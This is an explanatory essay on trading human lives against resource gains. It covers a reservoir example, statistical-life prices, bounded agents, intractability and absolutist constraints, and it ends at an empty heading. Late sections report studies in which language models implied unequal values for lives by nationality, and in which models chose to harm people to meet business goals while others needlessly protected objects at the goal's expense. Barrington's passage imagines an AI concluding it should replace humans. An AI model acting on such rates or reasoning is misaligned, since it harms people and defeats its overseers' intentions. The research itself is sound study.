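# Weighing human lives against resource gains when the full calculation is out of reach

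## The decision and the argument that it has no answer

Many decisions set a material gain against a risk to human life, such as where a government builds a dam, what speed limit it sets, or how much a firm spends on guard rails. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a standard method for such cases, though moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is appropriate for them. The method is also hard to apply in practice, because an act has more consequences than anyone can trace, and any one of them might change the answer.

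One could argue from this difficulty that an agent (a person, institution or machine that chooses between options) can never finish the calculation, so it never decides to trade lives for resources and is therefore safe. The early steps of this argument are well sourced, but the last ones have much less support.

### The reservoir

Suppose an agent can build a reservoir whose water and power would bring 50 million dollars, net of every cost except deaths. The dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a failure would kill 300 people downstream. Either nobody dies or 300 people do, but the expected number of deaths is 3, which is the average per dam if the agent built a great many dams like this one.

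To weigh deaths against dollars, the agent needs a price per death. The value of a statistical life is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If that value is 13 million dollars, three expected deaths cost 39 million, and building has a net benefit of 11 million.

This is an expected-value calculation. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Written out for the reservoir, with "do not build" counted as zero:

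| Outcome if the agent builds | Probability | Value (million dollars) | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam holds | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |
| The dam fails and 300 people die | 0.01 | 50 − 3,900 = −3,850 | −38.5 |
| Total | | | +11 |

The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest total. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces that rule to the statistician Leonard Savage and adds that the probabilities and the values may both be hard to compute.

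The verdict on the reservoir is easily reversed. The balance reaches zero if each life is valued at about 16.7 million dollars, and at any higher value the same facts count against building. A forgotten consequence can also reverse the verdict. If standing water breeds mosquitoes and the resulting disease adds one expected death, the balance falls by 13 million to −2 million. If the stored water also prevents two expected deaths in a drought, the balance rises to +24 million. A factor is anything that would change the value of an option if the agent took it into account. The example doesn't establish where the list of factors ends. The list also includes the coal that the dam's turbines would replace, the village under the new lake, the effect on the next dam's inspectors, and the children whom the 300 would have had.

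### Agents with limits

Real agents have to work through such lists with limited time, memory, information and computing power, so philosophers and computer scientists call them bounded agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items, and that later work suggests it may be as small as four. A person who considers a dozen factors for the reservoir therefore needs to write them down.

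Faster machines move the limits without removing them. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone with 140 independent beliefs who wants to make sure that they never contradict one another faces about 1.4 tredecillion items to check, a number with 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the items as pairs of beliefs, which cannot be right, since 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches the number of ways in which 140 beliefs can be true or false together.)

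In cases like this, some philosophers keep full consistency as the ideal and say that people ought to get as close to it as they can. Others say that a standard nobody can meet is the wrong standard. Neither group concludes that people with 140 beliefs have no reason to believe one thing rather than another, but the argument about the reservoir depends on something close to that conclusion.

### The argument in six steps

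No single published text seems to contain the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. A determinate answer here is a fact, given the agent's values and evidence, that a particular option is better or that the options are equally good.

1. A determinate answer about whether to build requires every relevant factor.
2. The relevant factors have no end.
3. A bounded agent can evaluate only some of them.
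4. So the agent reaches no determinate answer.
5. So the agent does not act.
6. So the agent does no harm.

The argument relies mainly on two inferences. The first is that the decision has no answer because it cannot be fully evaluated. The second is that, without an answer, inaction is safe.

The philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) set out the opening steps of this argument in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. He held that to show that an action is a duty, we would have to know every event it will affect "throughout an infinite future", the value of all those effects, and the same for every possible alternative. Our knowledge of causes falls far short of that, so we can never be sure that any action is the best one.

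But Moore also gave ethics a humbler task, to find out which of the few alternatives likely to occur to someone will produce the most good. He thought that success at this "would be sufficient for practical guidance". He also saw that the task depends on the large assumption that effects nobody can forecast will not generally reverse the balance of the effects we can forecast. If nobody can justify that assumption, he wrote, we have no rational ground for calling one of two actions even probably right. He thought that it might well be true, because the effects of a single act seem to become trifling over time. On Moore's view, then, a partial evaluation can give an answer if the assumption holds, which is the point in dispute.

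The philosopher David Kinney (2022) makes the same inference in computational terms in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, which attacks longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. He argues that there may be no efficient method for telling, from an arbitrary theory of how events are connected, which catastrophes are possible, and infers that a duty to prevent possible catastrophes gives no practical advice. To draw that inference, he explicitly assumes that a maxim meant to guide action in general must let us work out efficiently "for any given case" what it recommends.

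That is a lot to ask of a rule, which can give a clear result for the reservoir even if it fails on a problem with ten thousand linked events. Kinney grants much of this. He accepts that well-supported models show catastrophic climate change to be possible, and that costly action against it is warranted. He also accepts that the full calculation is out of reach, but he wants people to act anyway. He recommends that those who cannot compute the far future return to helping people who are in danger now, as one would wade into a pond to pull out a drowning child.

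The best-known source for the move to inaction is a story about robots in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 had a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulled the wagon out at once, but the bomb was also on the wagon, and R1 had failed to work out that it would come out with the battery. The designers therefore built a second robot to deduce the side effects of its plans. The bomb went off just after this robot had proved that pulling the wagon out would not change the colour of the walls. A third robot could tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it was still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb went off.

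Dennett used the story to introduce what he called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of it: how does a machine's program determine which beliefs the machine should re-examine when it acts? The story only partly supports the argument about the reservoir. As a thought experiment, it illustrates how a program with no sensible rule for ending its deliberations could sit still for ever. But it also includes R1, a bounded agent that ignored nearly everything and acted straight away, and the two robots that sat still lost their batteries.

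A more formal argument that a machine would fail to act comes from the theory of computation. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argued that a machine which learns moral principles from data and then tests each new action against all its earlier commitments might never finish the test. His example is a military drone that fails to decide between two actions. He concluded that such a machine is not a moral agent, because nobody can guarantee that it will always reach a decision. Safety would require a guarantee that the machine will always fail to decide when lives are at stake, but his argument is only that it might fail.

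There is direct evidence that agents with limited resources can still reach decisions. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* describes work by the economist Andrea Wilson on an agent with a fixed, small number of memory states, which receives noisy information over many rounds and then has to make one choice. Wilson worked out the best possible design for each number of states, and every one of those designs ends in a choice. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar point about machines. No physical system can fully maximize value, but systems that fall short, which the essay calls pseudo-agents, can still push toward particular goals.

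The closest match to the final step, in which computational difficulty becomes a source of safety, is a post on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed. It recommends treating the intractability results of computer science as "invigorating AI safety results", because hard problems will limit a very intelligent machine as they limit people. That claim concerns what a machine cannot accomplish, such as breaking a good cipher, but a machine could build a dam that may drown 300 people without breaking one. People who debate whether machines would kill for resources also tend to reason with rough magnitudes. One commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The figures may be badly wrong,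 but the commenter reached them without a complete list of factors.

### Five meanings of "cannot reach an answer"

The argument is appealing largely because its fourth step is imprecise. An agent may fail to reach an answer for at least five reasons, which differ in what would help and in what the agent can do in the meantime.

**The values do not settle it.** Suppose that the agent knows everything about the reservoir and has unlimited computing power, but its values don't determine whether an eighty-year-old's death counts as much as a child's, or whether people not yet born count at all. Then there may be no fact about which option is better, and more calculation can't supply the missing value. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) raised this problem in *Which consequentialism?* against proposals to build machines that judge acts by their consequences. They pointed out that consequentialist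 theories have numerous "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict.

**The sum has no limit.** If you add 1, subtract 1, and repeat forever, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. If an act's consequences went on forever in this way, they would have no total value, however clever the agent. Infinite totals cause a related problem. In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that if the world already contains infinite pleasure and infinite pain, no act changes either amount. A theory that compares totals would then rank ending world hunger equal to causing a famine, which is technically an answer, but a terrible one. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis.

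**No algorithm exists.** An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step. A problem is undecidable if every case has a correct answer but no algorithm gives the right answer in all cases, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for all programs.

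The words "for all programs" matter. Anyone can see that a program which prints one line and then ends will halt. Passamonti writes as though the theorem made it impossible for a machine to know in advance whether it will finish a given task, and that is too strong. (He also describes the obstacle as computational intractability, a term that belongs to problems which are solvable but slow.)

Comparing options can be undecidable too. The forum essay *everybody wants to rule the future* supposes that a genie supplies perfect probabilities for everything. It then applies known theorems to show that no algorithm can always tell which of two interventions leads to the better future, if the future has no end and the agent sees only part of the world. A reader objected that the problem looks far easier if the period of instability ends, and the author replied that nobody can fix the end date in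 advance. But an analyst who evaluates the reservoir over the dam's working life has already fixed one. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) treats actions themselves as idealized computer programs. In that model, an algorithm can predict harm but not benefit, so an act can be good even though no algorithm will show it. This result follows from the model's definitions, which are much more unusual than those needed to evaluate a dam.

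**Every algorithm is too slow.** In this case, an algorithm would give the right answer, but it would take absurdly long. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke explains the idea with the example of a salad bar in *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024).

A simple way to choose salad ingredients is to score the taste of each from −10 to +10 and use everything above some threshold. This takes one check per ingredient. But you would end up with sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, which each score high alone but are disgusting together. To be certain of finding the best salad, you have to score every combination. Each ingredient can be in or out, so 30 ingredients make 2<sup>30</sup> − 1, or 1,073,741,823, possible salads. Scoring one per second would take about 34 years, and one more ingredient would double that to 68.

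The two methods differ in how the work grows. The threshold rule has polynomial growth: the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or its cube. Kinney compares this to reading. If a book of 400 pages takes ten hours, one of 800 pages may take twenty or thirty, and will not take a thousand. Scoring every combination has exponential growth, in which each added item multiplies the work. Faster hardware buys surprisingly little against that. At a billion salads a second the 30-ingredient bar takes about one second, a bar of 50 takes 13 days, and a bar of 60 takes about 37 years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years for the last, which is the figure for one salad a second.)

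Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle, but not by any method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody has proved this for many important problems, but some of them are known to be NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. One problem with quickly checked solutions is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list, such as −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8, add up to zero. Finding such a group in a long list may take a lot of searching, but checking a proposed group, such as −3, −2 and 5, only requires adding it up. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for all problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found one, and most experts believe that none exists. Stenseke classes the search for the perfect salad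 as NP-hard, and finds similar obstacles in many ethical problems.

The number of combinations at the salad bar grows so quickly because the ingredients interact. If each factor in the reservoir decision added or subtracted a fixed amount, thirty factors would need only thirty valuations. Combinations have to be valued when one factor changes the weight of another, as when a flood is deadlier because it also cuts the only road. The people in the queue can still choose a salad, but the algorithm is too slow for them to prove it is the best one.

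**The answer can be found, but finding it takes time and money.** A geological survey of the dam site might take six months and 200,000 dollars, and replace the 1 in 100 estimate with a better one. Most complaints that a decision is too complicated are about cases like this, where the agent has to decide whether a better estimate is worth the time and money.

An agent's limited time and memory show, at most, that a complete evaluation would take too much computation or too long. They don't show that there is no fact about which option is better, which would be true only if the agent's values didn't cover the choice or the sum it was calculating didn't exist. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that has merely run out of time still has an estimate, +11 million dollars, while one whose values don't cover the reservoir has none to act on. If the first agent's program acts on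 the best estimate available when time runs out, it builds the dam.

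## Setting a rate of exchange between lives and resources

The reservoir's +11 million dollars depends on a price of 13 million dollars for each expected death, and economists get such prices mostly from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays 1,300 dollars a year more. If 10,000 workers take the riskier job, on average one more of them will die each year, and together they will earn an extra 13 million dollars a year, so their choices imply that the value of a statistical life is 13 million dollars.

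Surveys can produce the same kind of figure. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of asking 100,000 people how much they would pay to lower their own risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is 100 dollars, the group would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death.

Real jobs also differ in skill, location and comfort, so researchers have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else. Their results vary widely.

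### How far the official prices spread

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars for analyses in 2025 prices, up from 9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise. EPA (2024) recommends 10.7 million in 2022 dollars in its guidelines for economic analyses. The Department of Transportation's figure for that year is 12.5 million, a difference of 1.8 million dollars between two federal agencies.

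EPA got its number by fitting a curve to 26 estimates, from studies published between 1974 and 1991, and taking the curve's average. The highest of the 26 is more than twenty times the lowest. Each price gives a different balance for the reservoir, with its gain of 50 million dollars and its three expected deaths:

| Price per expected death (million dollars) | Where it comes from | Balance if the agent builds (million dollars) |
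|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | Lowest of EPA's 26 estimates | +46.0 |
| 10.7 | EPA's recommended figure | +17.9 |
| 14.2 | US Department of Transportation | +7.4 |
| 16.7 | Break-even price | 0 |
| 30.23 | Highest of EPA's 26 estimates | −40.7 |

(EPA's figures are in 2022 dollars and the department's are in 2025 dollars. The table ignores the difference.)

Five of the 26 estimates lie above the break-even price, and EPA's curve gives about a 19 percent chance that the price is that high. Because every dollar added to the price takes three dollars off the balance, the expected balance is the balance at the average price, +$17.9 million. An agent that maximizes expected value and trusts EPA's curve would build, knowing that it might have the price wrong.

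There are reasons not to trust the curve very much. EPA warns that most of the studies behind it use wage data that may contain considerable measurement error, and that the studies may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk. *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) concludes that the newer literature is rich enough to support a revision. In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi worries that the selection of estimates may be biased. He calls this price the most important single economic parameter in evaluating government regulations, so a biased choice would affect a great many decisions.

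The United Kingdom also uses a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life in full health. HM Treasury's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), a parliamentary answer, gives the official figure as 70,000 pounds per unit in 2020–21 prices. (The answer predates the current edition of the Treasury's guidance, *The Green Book* (2026).) Without discounting later years, a child with 70 healthy years ahead would count for 4.9 million pounds and an eighty-year-old with eight healthy years ahead for 560,000, whereas EPA's price is the same for both.

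EPA considered dividing its price for a life by the years a person has left, but decided against it. That method assumes that every year of life has the same value, and the evidence on age is mixed. Some wage studies find that the price peaks in middle age, some find no clear pattern, and others find that it keeps rising. Even a perfect survey of what people of each age will pay wouldn't settle whether a public authority should count a child's death for more.

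### What the price does not measure

The price applies only to small risks. A worker who accepts 1,300 dollars for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would almost certainly refuse to die for 13 million dollars, since the money would be no use to him. EPA says the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

If the dam is built, each of the 300 people downstream of the reservoir faces a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Spread evenly over the dam's 50-year working life, that risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is within the range EPA describes for its own regulations, up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. If most of the risk falls in the year when the reservoir first fills, that year's risk is well above the range, and the people downstream would probably want far more than 13 million dollars per expected death to accept it.

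The price also doesn't reflect who gets the money. In the wage example, the workers who take the risk get the extra pay. The people below the dam may get neither the water nor the power, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. According to EPA, a policy passes a benefit-cost test if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do. For this reason, EPA recommends also considering other information, including who gains and who loses.

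People also seem to care about the kind of risk. EPA lists eight contrasts that affect how people see a risk, such as whether it is voluntary, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in a catastrophe. A dam failure differs from a workplace accident on all three, but researchers don't agree on the size or even the direction of these effects. Richer people pay more for safety, and EPA raises its price as national income grows, but it makes a moral choice not to use a lower price for poorer people.

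In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome judges an outcome by how good it is for the people in it, regardless of what they would pay. The harm of a death then depends on the good things that the rest of the person's life would have contained. This directly addresses the difference between the child's death and the eighty-year-old's, and it avoids treating a rich person's willingness to pay as a measure of their wellbeing. But someone must still weigh one person's good against another's and then convert the result into dam revenue.

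### Refusing to trade at all

An agent could try to avoid setting a rate of exchange by refusing to put a price on life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. The agent may not violate one person's rights even to prevent several violations by others. Following such a rule seems to take very little computation, because the agent rules out any option that would kill an innocent person without adding up gains and losses.

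The dam will probably not kill anyone, which makes the rule hard to apply. If the rule forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it allows the agent to run a 99 percent risk of killing 300 people, but forbidding any risk of killing would rule out driving to the shops. The obvious compromise is to forbid acts above a threshold of risk, and Nozick himself considered a threshold that falls as the harm gets worse.

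Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he is doing it deliberately and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent, but you can't be sure which he is. If the rule allows you to shoot when you are at least 95 percent sure of his guilt, and you are 96 percent sure, you may shoot. If there are two such skiers on two mountains, each threatening ten people, you may shoot each one. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent, so the rule forbids shooting the pair.

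Dams raise the same difficulty. Suppose the threshold is a 2 percent chance of killing anyone, and each dam independently carries a 1 percent chance. One dam passes, two just pass at 1.99 percent, and three fail at 2.97 percent. It seems strange for an absolute prohibition to permit or forbid the third dam depending on whether the agent counts it as a separate act or as part of a programme.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot on weak evidence, and each claim has been respected. The two skiers together are not a further person who could be wronged. This removes the inconsistency, but a limit on each person's risk can allow many deaths. If a factory exposes 100 million people to a one in a million risk of death each, the limit doesn't stop it because each person's risk is tiny, yet about 100 people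 will die.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a different repair based on rounding. The agent estimates how seriously each option is expected to violate its duties, rounds that estimate to the nearest multiple of some number, and picks the option with the smallest rounded violation. It uses expected value only to break ties. Driving to the supermarket rounds to zero expected killings, so the agent may do it. If we count each expected death at the reservoir as one unit of violation, the dam scores 3. An agent that rounds to the nearest whole unit may not build the dam, however much money it would bring in. If the agent rounds to the nearest ten, the 3 becomes zero and it returns to the ordinary calculation, which still requires a price on lives.

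The size of the rounding unit therefore decides the case, and Barrington says only that the size depends on the context. He notes that an agent could split one certain killing into many acts, each with a chance of killing so small that it rounds to zero. He suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks, which requires the agent to keep a record of them.

In another of Barrington's examples, a revolver has 100 chambers, one of them loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing kills a woman named Amber, but not firing leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in place, firing only frightens her and nobody else is in danger. The agent has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save. It would not fire if it knew the chamber was loaded, and would have no reason to if it knew the chamber was empty. But if it doesn't know, the 0.01 expected killings can round to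 zero, and the chance of saving many people then favours firing. Barrington accepts that his agents break a standard principle of rational choice, but argues that this won't make them behave irrationally in practice. What a bounded agent may do also depends on what it has found out, since it may fire without checking the chamber but not after finding it loaded.

Barrington is mainly interested in AI systems, where his case for prohibitions is stronger. He imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million artificial beings ten times happier. A system built to maximize wellbeing might correctly calculate that it should replace us, a danger he calls catastrophic value maximization. Teaching the system that humans are worth more would give it a belief that is false on its own theory of value. A capable system might discover the error, or draw other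 bad conclusions from it. With a prohibition, the system can believe that replacing us would be better and still not do it.

He adds that if a system aims to kill millions of innocent people, it is much more likely that its builders gave it the wrong goals than that killing them is right. That argument works even for someone who rejects absolute prohibitions as a moral theory. But it depends on the prohibition being well specified, because a system forbidden to kill might do something equally bad that the rule doesn't mention.

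The reservoir decision is still hard to assess. An agent can recognize a plan to kill millions without much calculation, but checking whether a dam exceeds a risk threshold requires estimating the chance of failure and the number of deaths. Both depend on the same long list of factors.

### When neither option is better

If a dam would bring a gain of 50 million dollars and cause three expected deaths, some people would say that neither building it nor leaving the valley alone is better. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether the two options are equally good. If they were, one more dollar of gain would make building better. But someone who can't rank the options at 50 million dollars usually can't rank them at 51 million either, so the options were not equal.

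Suppose an agent's values establish only that an expected death costs between 10 and 25 million dollars. Three expected deaths then cost between 30 and 75 million. At every permitted price, not building is better if the dam gains less than 30 million, and building is better if it gains more than 75 million. For gains between those figures, including 50 and 51 million, some permitted prices favour building and others don't.

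In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated two options as incommensurable when neither is better and one could improve without becoming better than the other. He thought that valuing something properly sometimes involves refusing to compare it with certain other things, so that someone who would seriously consider giving up a friend for money doesn't understand friendship.

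Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that options like these can still be compared. A dam that gains only 10 million dollars is clearly worse than no dam, so the two are comparable. She argues that a small change in a single respect, such as a slightly larger gain, cannot make comparable options incomparable. If the gain rises in small steps to 50 million, the dam must therefore still be comparable with no dam, although it is not better, worse or equal. Chang calls this fourth relation parity. Critics answer that her argument resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter, yet the heap eventually disappears.

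A more basic objection is that there is an exact price, and the agent doesn't know it. The small-improvement argument would then show only the agent's ignorance, which more thought might remove. Chang replies with cases where ignorance is hard to believe. You may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of tea, and that a slightly better coffee doesn't change this. It would be odd if you were wrong about your own tastes every time. The reply is less convincing for the dam, because people are often unsure what they think about risks to strangers. Broome prefers a third explanation, that "better" is vague and has no sharp boundary in such cases.

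Population effects can widen the gap. Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome points out that this can't mean "equally good". Suppose a world without her were as good as one where she has a wellbeing of 4, and also as good as one where she has a wellbeing of 6. Then the two worlds that contain her would be equally good. But the second is better, because she is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

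Neutrality would have to be a gap instead, and gaps can hide definite losses. Suppose that adding someone with a wellbeing between 3 and 7 is neutral, and compare three worlds:

- In the first, one person exists and has a wellbeing of 10.
- In the second, she still has 10, and a newcomer has 4.
- In the third, she has 9, and a newcomer has 6.

The third world is better than the second because it has more total wellbeing, shared more equally. We assumed that the second is not worse than the first, so the third is not worse than the first either, even though the only person who exists in both has lost something. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, and he counts it against the idea that adding people is neutral. If he is wrong, a dam that changes who is born in the valley could be "not worse" even though it definitely harms people who already live there.

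More computing power would not close gaps like these. If the agent's values really leave the price open between 30 and 75 million, no amount of calculation will settle the choice about a dam at 50 million. The agent still has clear answers outside that range, such as at 20 or 80 million, and it can work those out without a complete list of factors, provided the missing ones are small enough.

### Rates implied by language models' choices

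Researchers have tried to measure the rates at which AI systems trade lives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly made language models choose between two outcomes. They then gave each outcome a number, so that the differences between the numbers matched how often a model picked one outcome over another, and used these numbers to calculate exchange rates. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

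Nobody seems to have set that rate on purpose, and the evidence for it is limited. A model forced to choose between two outcomes can't answer that they are equal or that it has no ranking, so a gap in its values would look like a rate of exchange. And if a model's choices respond only weakly to the number of lives, even a slight preference for one country produces a large ratio, because it takes a very large number of lives to offset it. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences language models express are highly unstable when the format of the question changes. The ten-to-one figure is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers were not even-handed in this test, but much weaker evidence of a fixed rate that would guide its actions.

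ManagerBench (2025), a test by Adi Simhi and colleagues, is closer to the reservoir case. It has a language model act as a manager and choose between an action that achieves a business goal but harms people and a safe action that does worse on the goal. In a second set of cases, the harmful action damages only objects, which helps show whether a model is weighing the harm to people or just avoiding anything that looks harmful. Many leading models of the time consistently chose to harm people to achieve the goal. Others avoided harming people but also protected the objects, and so did worse on the goal.

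The models and humans gave similar ratings of how harmful the actions were. The researchers concluded that the models recognized the harm but gave it the wrong priority. The harmful choices therefore came from the rate of exchange, and a longer list of factors would not have prevented them. Because the test requires a choice, it doesn't show whether a model would ever stop deliberating on its own.

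### A factor without a price

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particle pollution. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on new gas turbines. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, and EPA acknowledges that studies link fine particles to premature death.

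EPA gave uncertainty as its reason. It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the real effect depends on the weather, other chemicals in the air and how many people live nearby. It argued that its single figures had given the public a false sense of precision. It will keep counting the tons but will not put a dollar value on their effects "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that EPA can consider and value a health effect without monetizing it.

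Leaving a factor unpriced has the same effect on the sum as pricing it at zero, though an official who reads the whole document may still take it into account. If an analyst leaves out the reservoir's mosquitoes because the disease is too uncertain to value, the total is +11 million instead of −2 million.

Whether one part of the turbine rule is worthwhile depends on how much damage each ton of nitrogen oxides does, and EPA's document has no estimate of that. This part relaxes the limit on nitrogen oxides for certain large, efficient turbines. In EPA's lower scenario, each year's new turbines cost an extra 3.91 million dollars to build and save fuel worth 14.33 million over 30 years, with later savings discounted at 3 percent a year. The net saving is equivalent to about 530,000 dollars a year. The same turbines emit an extra 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they do so for 30 years,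 relaxing the limit is worthwhile only if each ton does less than about 11,000 dollars of damage, or about 9,000 with a discount rate of 7 percent.

Another part of the rule tightens the limits on other turbines at a cost of 19.4 million dollars, and a price of zero makes the cleaner air from that part look like a pure loss. EPA estimates that the whole rule will save between 33.8 and 87.0 million dollars, again at 3 percent. Its yearly figures for nitrogen oxides up to 2032 add up to between a fall of 765 tons and a rise of 220 tons, so the missing factor could count for or against the rule.

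In a rebuttal, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future point out that EPA had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still put a dollar figure on costs, which are uncertain too. The turbine analysis supports their point about costs. EPA had no data on what the cheaper controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and noted that the result was probably too high. It could have treated the health effects the same way, with a rough figure and a warning.

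In another case, pricing the health effects turns a net gain into a net loss. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates the effects of EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which also increases ordinary air pollution. The estimated loss in health benefits is more than double the savings that EPA claims. These estimates rely on the kind of models that EPA says it doesn't trust, so they won't persuade everyone. But leaving out the health effects would require just as much confidence that they are too small to matter.

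EPA issued the turbine rule before it was confident in a price, with the tons of pollution in one table and the savings in another.

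## Whether an endless list of factors leaves the answer open

EPA's analysts left out one price that they knew about, but an estimate for the reservoir leaves out far more, including effects that nobody has noticed. An omission matters to the choice only if it could turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse, and an agent can sometimes rule that out without examining what it has omitted.

Suppose the agent has evaluated the main factors and the balance is +11 million dollars, with an endless list of factors still to go. It knows that the next factor can move the balance by at most 4 million either way, the one after that by at most 2 million, and each later one by at most half the limit before it. Together, the remaining factors can move the balance by at most 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 million. Even if all of them count against the dam, the final balance is at least +3 million, so the agent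 can tell that building is better even though it will never know the exact balance.

With limits of 8 million, 4 million, 2 million and so on, the remaining factors could total 16 million. The final balance could then be anywhere from −5 million to +27 million, so the agent can't yet tell which option is better. But once the agent evaluates one more factor, the rest can total at most 8 million. Unless that factor subtracts 3 million or more, the balance will exceed 8 million, and building will be the better option whatever the remaining factors turn out to be.

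In general, an agent can tell which option is better once the running total, ignoring its sign, exceeds a bound on the combined effect of everything left out. Before then, the question may still have an answer. Limits of 8, 4, 2 and so on guarantee that the whole sum has a definite total, even if the agent doesn't yet know whether that total is above zero. If it is exactly zero, the agent could keep narrowing the range for ever without learning the sign, but the options are then equally good and it loses nothing by picking either.

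So an endless list doesn't by itself leave the answer open, but the limits have to shrink quickly enough. If they are 1 million, half a million, a third of a million and so on, their sum grows without end even though each is smaller than the one before. About 33,600 factors at these limits, all counting against the dam, would cancel the 11 million.

The bound also has to cover combinations of factors, because factors can interact, as the ingredients do in Stenseke's salads. A blocked road or a late flood warning may do little harm alone, but together they could trap a whole village.

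### Totals that depend on the order

Some endless lists have no definite total at all. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, described one that they called the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the payoff depends on how many tosses that takes:

| Toss of the first heads | Chance | Payoff (dollars) | Chance × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
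| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

The table continues forever in the same pattern. Adding the last column from the top gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches 0.69 dollars. If you still use every entry exactly once but take two losses after each gain, you get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which approaches 0.35 dollars.

This can happen because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. You can reach a total of 100 dollars by adding gains until you pass 100, then losses until you drop below it, then gains again, and so on. The entries shrink toward zero, so the overshoots do too, and the total closes in on 100. The same method can produce any other total, including a negative one.

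The game's description gives no obvious reason to prefer one order of addition over another. A dam would raise the same problem if its total gains and total losses were both infinite, since an analyst could add up the consequences by date, by distance from the valley or by probability. Limits of 4 million, 2 million, 1 million and so on prevent this by capping total gains and total losses at 8 million each, so every order gives the same result.

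Philosophers disagree about whether the Pasadena game has a value. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, notes that Kenny Easwaran found a "weak expectation" of 0.69 dollars for it, meaning that someone who plays many times will very probably average close to that amount per game. It's less clear why someone who plays only once should value the game at that amount. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite value for the game is consistent with the standard axioms of decision theory. In *Perplexing expectations*, they suggest that further axioms might settle the matter. Until someone finds convincing ones, the game has no determinate value for an agent that accepts only the standard axioms.

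### When the stakes have no upper limit

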